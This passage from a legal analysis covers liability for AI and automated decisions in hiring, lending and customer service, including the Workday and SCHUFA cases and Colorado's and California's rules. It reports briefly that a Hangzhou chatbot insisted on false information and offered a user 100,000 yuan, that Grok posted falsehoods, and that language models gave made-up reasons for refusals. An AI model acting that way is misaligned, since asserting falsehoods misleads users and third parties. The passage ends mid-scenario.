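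The Hangzhou Internet Court in China also ruled for a company, in a case that became widely known in January 2026. A man had asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it gave him false information about one of the campuses. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer. The court held that an AI system cannot make a binding promise of its own and that the developer had not adopted this one. It also found that the developer had taken reasonable precautions, including warnings to users, and that the man had not proved a loss.

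Rivers and the Chinese judges agreed that a chatbot is not a legal person, but Rivers concluded that the chatbot's words were Air Canada's, while the Hangzhou judges concluded that the chatbot's promise could not be attributed to anyone. The facts explain much of the difference. Air Canada had put a chatbot on its own website to tell customers about its fares, so a customer could reasonably take the answers as the airline's position. The Hangzhou chatbot offered a stranger 100,000 yuan over a fact about a university, and nobody could reasonably think that its developer had decided to make that offer. A shop's chatbot that answers questions about the shop's returns is much closer to Air Canada's.

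German judges have taken a stricter view of developers than the judge in Georgia did. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely posted that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. An interim order rests on a quick review of the evidence, and this one concerned a public post about a third party rather than an answer to a customer.

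### "We only supply software"

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday under the federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications, and Mobley sued it rather than the employers. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software since 2017 and had received only rejections. One arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

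Those laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted half of this argument, that Workday was not acting as an employment agency. An employment agency "procures" workers, which means finding them, but Mobley had found the vacancies himself and encountered Workday's software only when he applied.

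But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Earlier courts had held that an outside firm becomes an agent when an employer gives it a job that employers traditionally do themselves. Rejecting applicants and deciding who gets an interview is such a job, and Mobley claimed that Workday's customers had given it to the software. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a human contractor. She compared it to a case in which an outside administrator had calculated pensions from tables that paid women less. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

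A software vendor may be an employer's agent if its product makes its own assessment of applicants instead of only applying the employer's rule. The vendor does not become an agent merely because the employer uses the product to discriminate. For example, if an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the employer has made the decision and the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in it.

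Lin also described a gap in liability that would open if vendors could never be agents. In Lin's example, a vendor secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers that use it do not know. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer could not be liable for intentional discrimination without knowing about it, so if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be.

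At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Lin decided only that Mobley had a plausible case. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he had given no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. She let him continue with his disparate impact claim, which does not require intent. She also rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have accepted that argument. A higher court could therefore still end the age claim for a reason unrelated to AI.

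### What 100 rejections can prove

Lin treated Mobley's record as evidence that the software might be biased. The plaintiffs say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. If each of Mobley's applications had independently had that average chance of success, the chance of 100 failing in a row would have been less than one in 2,000.

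His chances were surely not average each time, though. Employers can repeatedly reject a person whose experience doesn't appeal to them without discriminating. Real differences between applicants may similarly explain some of the repeated rejections in the pymetrics records. The calculation also doesn't separate the effect of race from that of age, or the effect of the software from that of the recruiters who used it. His record justifies an investigation, but only a comparison of many applicants can establish bias.

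Mobley alleges in his complaint that Workday's tools also incorporate pymetrics assessments. Bommasani and colleagues' findings on those assessments are not evidence about the features that Workday itself built or bought.

### More than 15,000 plaintiffs

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join the age claim. US age discrimination law permits a "collective" action, in which people must opt in, whereas an ordinary class action can include people who have done nothing. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday from 24 September 2020 and whom it did not recommend. To belong, a person must meet three conditions:

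- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or the software rejected the application automatically.

Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone and that its software can't reject people without some employer involvement. Lin answered that software can take part in a decision without making all of it. One Workday feature rates the match between an applicant's skills and the job as strong, good, fair or low, and an applicant rated "low" could count as someone Workday had not recommended. She also held that the applicants could proceed together regardless of how much weight each employer gave the ratings. Such a claim therefore doesn't automatically fail because a recruiter made the final decision. The EU's highest court had reasoned similarly about credit scores in its 2023 SCHUFA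 judgment.

This step requires only a plausible claim that the applicants faced the same policy, and its sole effect is that they receive notice of the case. After both sides exchange evidence, the company can ask the judge to reconsider and break up the group.

Workday also argued that its tools may affect applicants differently at different employers. Lin replied that a shared policy can have a provable overall effect even if it has none in some parts of an organisation. In the pymetrics records, pooling hid large disparities in individual positions, which illustrates the difficulty for plaintiffs. Pooling gives applicants one question that a court can answer for everyone, but the gap may look small. The gaps are larger when each position is analysed separately, but the company can then argue that the applicants have nothing in common.

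### The search for the data

The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the records that would settle the matter. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that on 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests. She held that the results were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned the tests in a public fact sheet, but she held that this did not waive its right to keep the results secret.

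Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand it from them. But some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. She encouraged everyone to cooperate, and ordered Workday to produce the workforce reports it files with the government about its staff, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring.

Maatman and colleagues, whose firm Duane Morris defends employers, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays confidential. This is sensible for a company that fears being sued, but it means that people rejected by a tool may be unable to get the best evidence about it, while the vendor tells customers that it tests for bias.

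### The rulings and filings of 2026

The plaintiffs in Mobley v. Workday later added claims under California's employment discrimination law, which Workday said did not apply to people who live and seek work in other states. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (Bussing), an employment lawyer reviews an order of 6 March 2026 in the case and sums up its effect as "not much, carry on".

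The order of 22 June 2026 was more important. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin let the California claims proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Workday had argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. Lin held that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring. A vendor in California could therefore be liable to an applicant in Ohio even when California law does not reach the Ohio employer. She struck out a new theory, which the plaintiffs had added without permission, that Workday was liable as an employer because it uses the tools on its own applicants.

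On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked for permission to bring a class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which links to the court filings, reports that Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Judge Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of these people, and that employers decided whom to reject. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case do not include it. If that is right, it is a serious weakness in an age claim. Only a few of the employers in the plaintiffs' statements had switched on the features at issue:

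| Employers named by the plaintiffs | Number | Reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Had enabled a challenged feature | 112 | Rejection or silence |
| Had not enabled one | Nearly 500 | Rejection or silence |

The matching outcomes are weak evidence for Workday's view that its AI made no difference, since most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence. A useful comparison would measure how often older and younger applicants advanced at each kind of employer. The table does support Workday's narrower point that many people who applied through its platform may never have encountered its AI.

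No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The case also will not directly decide what an employer owes a rejected applicant, because Mobley did not sue the employers. However, Lin assumed that employers remain liable when they delegate hiring, and her reasoning lets applicants sue the vendor as well.

### A score as a credit report

Two job applicants filed *Kistler v. Eightfold* in California in January 2026. Eightfold's software rates applicants from 0 to 5 on how well they are likely to suit a job. The plaintiffs argue that this rating and the profile behind it form a consumer report, the legal category that includes credit reports and background checks. This argument does not require them to prove bias. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, an employer must tell an applicant before it obtains a consumer report, and give her a copy before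 it rejects her because of it. She can then dispute any mistakes.

If the argument succeeds, an applicant will need to show that Eightfold made a report about her and that she did not get the notice and the copy. She will not need thousands of other people's results. That would suit someone whose CV was misread much better than a disparate impact claim, because the error might affect nobody else.

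The case depends on whether Eightfold assembles information about people for others to use, as a credit bureau does, or only gives employers a tool for analysing what applicants send them. The plaintiffs say it gathers information from outside the application. Eightfold denies this and says it works with data from applicants and its customers. The comparison with a credit bureau is weaker when an employer's software relies more on the application alone. A victory would give the plaintiffs a right to see their scores but would not require those scores to be fair.

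### "The model decided"

Lenders and employers that run their own automated rules have no vendor to blame, and government agencies have not accepted the formula as an excuse for a refusal. In July 2025 Earnest, a US company that refinances student loans, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that it had failed to test its AI underwriting models for disparate impact and that one of them used the average default rate of the borrower's college.

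Such a variable can be unfair to individuals even if it predicts defaults. Suppose two nurses have the same income, debts and credit score, but 12% of former students from the first nurse's college default, compared with 3% from the second's. The lender gives the first nurse a lower score because other people missed payments. If Black and Hispanic students more often attend colleges with high default rates, as the attorney general alleged, the variable also lowers their scores as a group. In Cook and Kazinnik's test, language models charged Howard graduates more than Brigham Young graduates, which suggests how a similar gap could arise without anyone choosing such a variable.

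The attorney general also objected to a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, and to notices that gave rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. Besides paying, Earnest agreed to test its models and report on its compliance. The settlement shows what a regulator thinks the law requires of a lender, but no court examined the evidence, so it does not establish that Earnest's model discriminated.

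iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that in 2020 the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that this excluded more than 200 qualified applicants. One applicant discovered this by submitting the same application twice with different dates of birth. She was rejected with the earlier date and offered an interview with the later one. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000, or at most about $1,800 per applicant, without admitting it had broken the law.

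An age limit written into software needs no AI, although many commentators called this the EEOC's first AI discrimination settlement. The spreadsheet in Lin's example could apply the same kind of fixed rule. The case confirms that an employer cannot avoid accountability for a program that follows its instructions. It offers little guidance on a model that learns from past hiring data to prefer younger people, because nobody wrote that rule and changing one birth date might not reveal it.

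### The Apple Card

An official inquiry can also clear a lender. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He wrote that staff could not explain the difference and blamed the algorithm. Other couples reported similar gaps, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card.

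The department examined the bank's records on nearly 400,000 applicants in New York and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The bank had assessed spouses as individuals and could explain the decisions that people had complained about. Spouses who share their money can still have different credit histories, for example if one holds the mortgage in their own name while the other only has permission to use a partner's card.

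This was stronger evidence than the couples' stories, because the department could compare large numbers of men and women with similar finances, while each couple could see only two credit limits. It settled a legal question, but not whether credit histories themselves disadvantage women whose husbands have traditionally held the household's accounts. The department also criticised the bank's customer service and its failure to explain its decisions clearly. If an employee told a customer only that the algorithm had decided, neither of them could tell whether the decision reflected a lawful difference in credit history or discrimination.

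### Harm that never reaches a court

Moffatt had a screenshot, a clear policy to compare it with and a loss of several hundred dollars. Few customers have all three. The tribunal's fees came to CA$125, which Moffatt recovered only by winning. A shopper who has lost CA$40 on a coat would have to risk about three times that amount to make a claim. Even if a retailer's chatbot misinforms 2,000 people a month, the retailer may never face a claim.

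Job applicants can't tell from a rejection whether software or a person made the decision. A woman who applied to tutor for iTutorGroup learned that she had been rejected for her age only because she reapplied with a false date of birth. Borrowers who are refused loans in the United States do receive reasons, but these may be wrong, as the Massachusetts attorney general alleged in Earnest's case.

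When a claim goes ahead, both sides have reasons to settle. The company avoids a public ruling and the release of its records, and the claimant avoids years of expense. The settlement amount reflects the cost and risk of a trial as well as the harm, so its size doesn't prove how serious the harm was or that the company was at fault. The number of cases is also a poor measure of how often AI outputs are wrong, because it leaves out people who never learned of an error and includes suspicions that turn out to be mistaken, as with the Apple Card.

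In the age discrimination claim against Workday, the company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. The applicants can't check, because employers and Workday hold the records containing the scores.

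## What the law requires of the organisation that uses the AI

A person rejected by software may have a right to an explanation, a correction or a human review. This usually depends on how the law classifies the software's role in the decision. If the software's score was only advice, the law treats the decision as made by the manager who read it, and many rules on automated decisions do not apply. Legislators and courts differ on when a score counts as only advice.

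### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

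A company can use the word "solely" to argue that the rule does not apply, either by adding a person to the process or by pointing to a person at another company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made the second argument before the Court of Justice of the European Union in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which would tell her only in general terms how it calculated scores. SCHUFA argued that it supplied a probability and that the lender made the decision.

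In December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when granting, changing or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. SCHUFA's argument would also have left the borrower with no way to get an explanation. The lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency would not have had to explain the score because it had not refused the loan.

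The Court did not set a percentage at which a decision "draws strongly" on a score. A lender that refuses 98% of applicants below a certain score plainly meets the test, but one that refuses 60% of those below it and 40% of those above it might not. The judgment was about a credit agency, and how it applies to a hiring vendor is less certain. But its reasoning would fit an EU employer that rejects everyone its vendor marks "do not recommend", as employers in the pymetrics records typically did.

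In February 2025, the Court ruled on how companies must explain automated decisions (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision. The Court held that the company must explain, in terms the customer can follow, which of their data the system used and how. Providing a formula or describing every step in the calculation is not enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough, for example that the customer would have passed with two fewer late payments. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

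The explanation has to describe the procedure the system applied. A lender therefore can't have a language model write a plausible reason afterwards. In Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage test, models cited credit history as a reason for refusing applications that contained no credit history.

UK law has since become more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and since February 2026 most automated decisions no longer need one of the three justifications that article required. The older limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. When a decision lacks meaningful human involvement, the organisation must still tell the person about it and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A UK employer may therefore leave rejections to software, but must provide these safeguards.

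### Colorado's "materially influence" test

Colorado's law can apply even when a person made the final decision, if the AI's output affected the outcome. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in employment, lending, housing, insurance and several other fields. An output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring applicants or narrowing the choice between them.

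The act replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) report in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* that the legislature dropped the duty to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as well as the requirements for risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. A Colorado employer can therefore comply with the new act without testing its software for bias, but it can still be liable under anti-discrimination law if the results are discriminatory.

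A rejected applicant can't see what influenced a manager, so the state's attorney general has proposed a presumption. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the law would presume that a score influenced the decision if it concerned the applicant, the manager saw it or it filtered what the manager saw, and it matched the outcome. The employer could then rebut the presumption. The notice put forward two standards for doing so:

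| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An output doesn't count if it was | Trifling, trivial or incidental | Not a substantial factor |
| Evidence that helps the employer | The manager recorded her own judgement before seeing the score, or never saw it | The manager independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to decide |

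Suppose a recruiter sees a score of 0.43, reads the CV for ten minutes and rejects the applicant. The employer would struggle under Standard 1, because the recruiter saw the score before forming a view, but could well succeed under Standard 2. An interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2, according to a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

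The experiments on reviewers are a reason to prefer Standard 1. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring study could read the CVs and still reproduced a moderately biased tool's preferences almost exactly. Under Standard 2, an employer could present that kind of reading as independent review. Recording the judgement before the score appears provides much better evidence that the score did not shape it, though it takes up most of the time the software saves.

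Crenshaw objects to the presumption itself, because it covers a trained reviewer who agrees with the tool for her own reasons. Agreement is weak evidence of influence. If a tool and a recruiter each independently reject 60% of applicants, the tool will still have rejected 60% of the people the recruiter rejects. But the presumption only settles who must produce evidence, and the employer is the one that can record what its recruiter did. EPIC, a privacy organisation that commented jointly with two consumer and children's groups, worries instead that companies could use parts of the draft to evade responsibility.

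The act does not cover some outputs that can decide a case. It excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer, as long as they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. An AI summary of an interview may therefore not be covered, even if the hiring manager never opens the transcript. The act also does not cover retail refunds, so the shopper with the coat would have to rely on consumer law or on a claim like Moffatt's against Air Canada.

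### California's higher threshold

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also start to apply to companies on 1 January 2027, but they cover fewer systems. The technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations also apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue or that handle or sell a lot of personal data, whereas Colorado has no such size limit.

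A business covered by California's rules must tell people before it collects their data for an automated decision. It must also let them either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. However, an employer need not offer an opt-out or an appeal in hiring if it uses the tool solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A rejected applicant might want to dispute whether the tool meets those conditions.

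California's civil rights regulations, which took effect in October 2025, make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in an employment discrimination case. This gives employers a reason to test, which Colorado's act doesn't do directly. The regulations also require employers to keep data from automated systems for four years.

These thresholds lead to different results when a manager reads the whole file carefully and then agrees with the software:

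| Law | When its rules on automated decisions apply | A careful manager who agrees with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is solely automated, or a company draws strongly on another's score | Probably outside the rules |
| UK law since February 2026 | No meaningful human involvement | Outside |
| Colorado | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Presumed inside under the draft rules, but the employer can rebut this |
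| California | The business uses the output without human involvement | Outside |

Standard 2 would bring Colorado closer to California, because much of the evidence that rebuts Colorado's presumption would also show human involvement in California.

### What makes human review count

In Colorado, an applicant rejected with the help of a covered system can ask for "meaningful human review". The employer must offer it "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. An employer that rejects 2,300 people for one vacancy may argue that it can't review everyone who asks. If 5% ask and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 38 hours, roughly one working week.

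The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. This is the easiest of the five conditions to meet formally, since the manager in the ICO's example who glanced at the red scores could have changed any of them. Authority is of little use without enough time to review the decision, and the act doesn't mention time.

The reviewer must consider relevant, available primary evidence. For an interview, this would be the recording or transcript, not the AI's summary, and for a loan, documents such as payslips and bank statements. This requirement is easier to meet when software reads CVs than when it scores games. If a game measures risk-taking by having an applicant inflate virtual balloons, nobody can judge from the log whether she took the right amount of risk, so the reviewer would have to rely on other evidence about her.

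The act also requires training but does not specify what it must cover. A session on how to operate the software might meet the wording of this requirement, but even training about automation errors only partly helped the students in Skitka's flight experiment.

The reviewer must also not "default to the system output". Proving a breach of this takes a run of cases, because in any single case a reviewer who agrees after careful thought and one who agrees automatically reach the same result. Suppose that 8% of an employer's rejections are wrong and that its reviewer catches half of the mistakes. She would then reverse 4% of rejections, and the chance that she would reverse none of 200 is 0.96²⁰⁰, or about one in 3,500. A record of 200 reviews with no reversals would therefore be strong evidence of defaulting, unless the employer could show that its tool makes very few mistakes.

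Finally, the reviewer needs enough information to understand what the system is for, where it fails, what kinds of data it uses and which factors produced the output. The act requires vendors to supply much of this information but lets them protect trade secrets. Many firms would find this condition hard to meet, since only a minority in the UK financial survey said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth.

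Crenshaw argues that the draft rules on human review go too far because the act requires only a trained person with authority to override the system. That description leaves out the conditions that separate effective review from nominal review: primary evidence, the ban on defaulting to the system's output, and information about the system.

The EU AI Act, a separate law from the GDPR, classes software that filters job applications or assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires the vendor to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

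| | Colorado | California | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to change the result | Required | Required | Required |
| Evidence beyond the output | Relevant, available primary evidence | Any other relevant information | No specific rule in Article 14 |
| Deference to the machine | The reviewer must not default to the output | The reviewer must analyse the output | The overseer must be able to stay aware of automation bias |
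| When review takes place | After a refusal, if the person asks | Before the decision, if the business wants to stay outside the rules | While the system is in use |

Colorado's law sets the better test for reviewing an individual decision, but it helps only people who know they can ask for a review. The AI Act is meant to protect applicants who never complain, but staff may never override a tool's output even when the tool makes it easy to do so.

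The AI Act's duties for these systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not ready. The amendment also weakens a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures that support such understanding. But the amendment also lets organisations that deploy AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which removes an obstacle for employers that want to check their results.

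### Who pays

Under Colorado's act, using automated technology does not excuse a company from any duty or liability under state or federal law, including the laws on discrimination and consumer protection. Connecticut adopted a similar rule for discrimination in 2026, so an employer there can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of AI. Connecticut employers must also state in certain layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

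If an AI-influenced decision breaks Colorado's anti-discrimination law, the court divides fault between the employer and the vendor. If an applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the employer 70% at fault, the employer owes $70,000 and the vendor $30,000. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the applicant may lose the vendor's $30,000, because the act doesn't itself make either company pay the other's share, although existing law might.

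The GDPR protects the claimant better on this point. When two organisations are responsible for harm from the same unlawful processing, she can claim the whole amount from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. If one of them has no money, the other bears the loss.

In Colorado, a vendor is liable only if the employer used the product as the vendor intended, advertised or agreed. If an employer buys software to schedule interviews and uses its response-time data to rank applicants, only the employer is liable for the ranking. Vendors therefore have a reason to define permitted uses narrowly, and employers have a reason to read those definitions.

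Vendors' contracts often require customers to cover the vendor's legal costs. Colorado voids such a term where it would protect a company from paying for its own part in discriminatory decisions. If a biased product leaves the vendor owing $30,000 and the employer $70,000, neither can use the contract to pass its share to the other. Both may still buy insurance. The ban covers only discrimination, so a contract can still shift the cost of other errors, such as the software misreading a CV for reasons unrelated to any protected group.

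Only the attorney general can enforce the employer's duties under the act to send notice and to grant a review, so an applicant can't sue under the act when the employer fails to do either.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

People refused credit in the United States had a right to know why long before lenders used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. If it relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

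Finding the principal reasons takes some calculation. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods for a scoring system that awards points. A lender may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest behind. The two comparisons can disagree, as in this invented example:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
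|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | 20 | 35 (15 more) | 50 (30 more) |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 50 (20 more) | 55 (25 more) |
| Income | 40 | 45 (5 more) | 52 (12 more) |

Under one method, her main problem is a short credit history, and under the other it is her debts. Both answers are truthful, but they suggest different remedies. The main problem is harder to identify with machine-learning models, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others and there may be no separate points for each factor to compare.

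The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a lender can't use a model so complex that the lender is unable to give accurate reasons, and can't just tick the nearest reason on a standard form. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 documents, retreating from much of its earlier guidance. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it applies even if the circulars are withdrawn. A notice that gives "Other" as the reason, as Mistral-7B often did in the mortgage test, would still breach that duty.

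Colorado lets a lender include the state's required information in its federal notice instead of sending two notices. *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft from the Colorado Department of Law, would require the combined notice to tell the borrower how to learn more about the system, correct her data and request human review. The draft also covers decisions for which a bank sends no federal notice. In one example, software infers from a customer's location, credit score and payment history that she is unlikely to repay her card debt, and the bank passes the debt to collectors. The bank would have to explain that inference to her.

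The August draft would impose similar duties on employers. An employer would have to give the principal reasons for a rejection, disclose any score used in the decision and describe what the software and the people each contributed. An employer that could not accurately explain how the system influenced the decision would be in breach. The CFPB took much the same position on lending in its circulars.

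### The dispute over disparate impact

A rejected applicant cannot learn from any of these notices whether the software treats her whole group worse. Disparate impact law covers such group differences, but the federal government now opposes much of it. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to eliminate this liability as far as possible. The order's main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will choose people by race to even out the numbers.

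If a tool recommends 58% of White applicants and 41% of Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.71. Federal employment law forbids the quickest fix, which is to lower the pass mark for Black applicants. The employer has lawful options, such as removing a measure that doesn't predict performance or defending the tool as necessary for the job.

If the law required proof of intent, organisations could escape liability for many automated systems, because a model has no intentions and the people who bought it may not know what it does. The adverse impact against Black applicants in the 82 pymetrics positions could have arisen without anyone at pymetrics or its customers wanting it. One of Mobley's claims against Workday has already failed because it required proof of intent.

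Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue even if federal agencies bring no cases. The legal basis for these claims is weaker in lending because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact. Regulators and courts interpreted the act to cover it, and in November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing it from Regulation B. Mortgage borrowers can also sue under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 allows disparate impact claims.

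The Justice Department issued a legal opinion on disparate impact in June 2026, and 14 states published a reply in September. Neither binds the courts. States can enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did in its settlement with the student lender Earnest three months after the executive order, and private claimants can later challenge decisions a company makes now. A company that operates nationally therefore can't safely stop testing for unequal results just because federal agencies have lost interest in them.

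### Enforcement

New York City passed one of the first laws on hiring software, enforced since July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates in the city must have an independent bias audit of the tool from the past year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, as relying on the tool's score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule a human conclusion.

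*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found published audits from only 18 of the 391 employers it checked. The missing audits don't prove that the other 373 broke the law, because some may have used no such tool and others may have concluded that their managers gave the score too little weight for the law to apply. An applicant can't tell whether an employer without a published audit has broken the law.

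The city did little to check whether companies complied. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Relying on complaints will miss breaches of a notice duty, because people who got no notice don't know that a tool assessed them.

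German regulators have acted on individual complaints about credit. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit record and a high income. When he asked why, the bank told him only in general terms how its scoring worked. Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000 in 2025 for failing to explain automated refusals properly. Both fines were for poor explanations and do not show that the refusals were wrong.

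Colorado has given its attorney general $46,190 for the first year, assuming that the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. This correction period works for a missing web page, but an applicant who receives a notice two months late may find that the job has been filled. From January 2028, he must report each year how many cases he has brought and how many companies failed to correct their violations in time, so any lack of enforcement will at least be visible.

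The developer xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 law in April 2026, before it took effect, and the Justice Department joined in support. Their challenge helped push the legislature towards the narrower act. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups asked for more time to comply at the hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw notes that the attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but this promise does not bind him later. The act requires him to adopt final rules on notices and human review by 1 January 2027.

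### One rejected applicant under three laws

Suppose a woman applies for a job at a large retailer in January 2027. The retailer's screening software misreads her six years of experience as two and scores her 0.43. A manager spends four seconds on her file and confirms the rejection.

In Germany, she has a strong argument that this was a solely automated decision under Article 22. The retailer would need a legal basis for it, and she could demand human intervention and an explanation of how the system used her data. She could complain to the regulator for free. The AI Act's oversight duties would not help her, because they start 11 months later.

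In Colorado, the retailer must describe the decision and the software's role within 30 days. She can probably have the two years corrected to six, since that is a factual error, but she can't demand that the retailer correct the score. She can then ask for a review that meets the five conditions. If the retailer ignores her, she can complain to the attorney general but can't sue over the missing review.

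In California, four seconds would hardly count as analysing the output and other relevant information, so the regulations probably apply. The retailer should have given her a notice before processing her application, and she can ask what the system produced and how the retailer used it. She can opt out or appeal only if the hiring exception doesn't apply. It might not apply here, because a tool that misreads dates may not work for its purpose.

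Now suppose that the manager spends two minutes on her CV but misses the mistake too:

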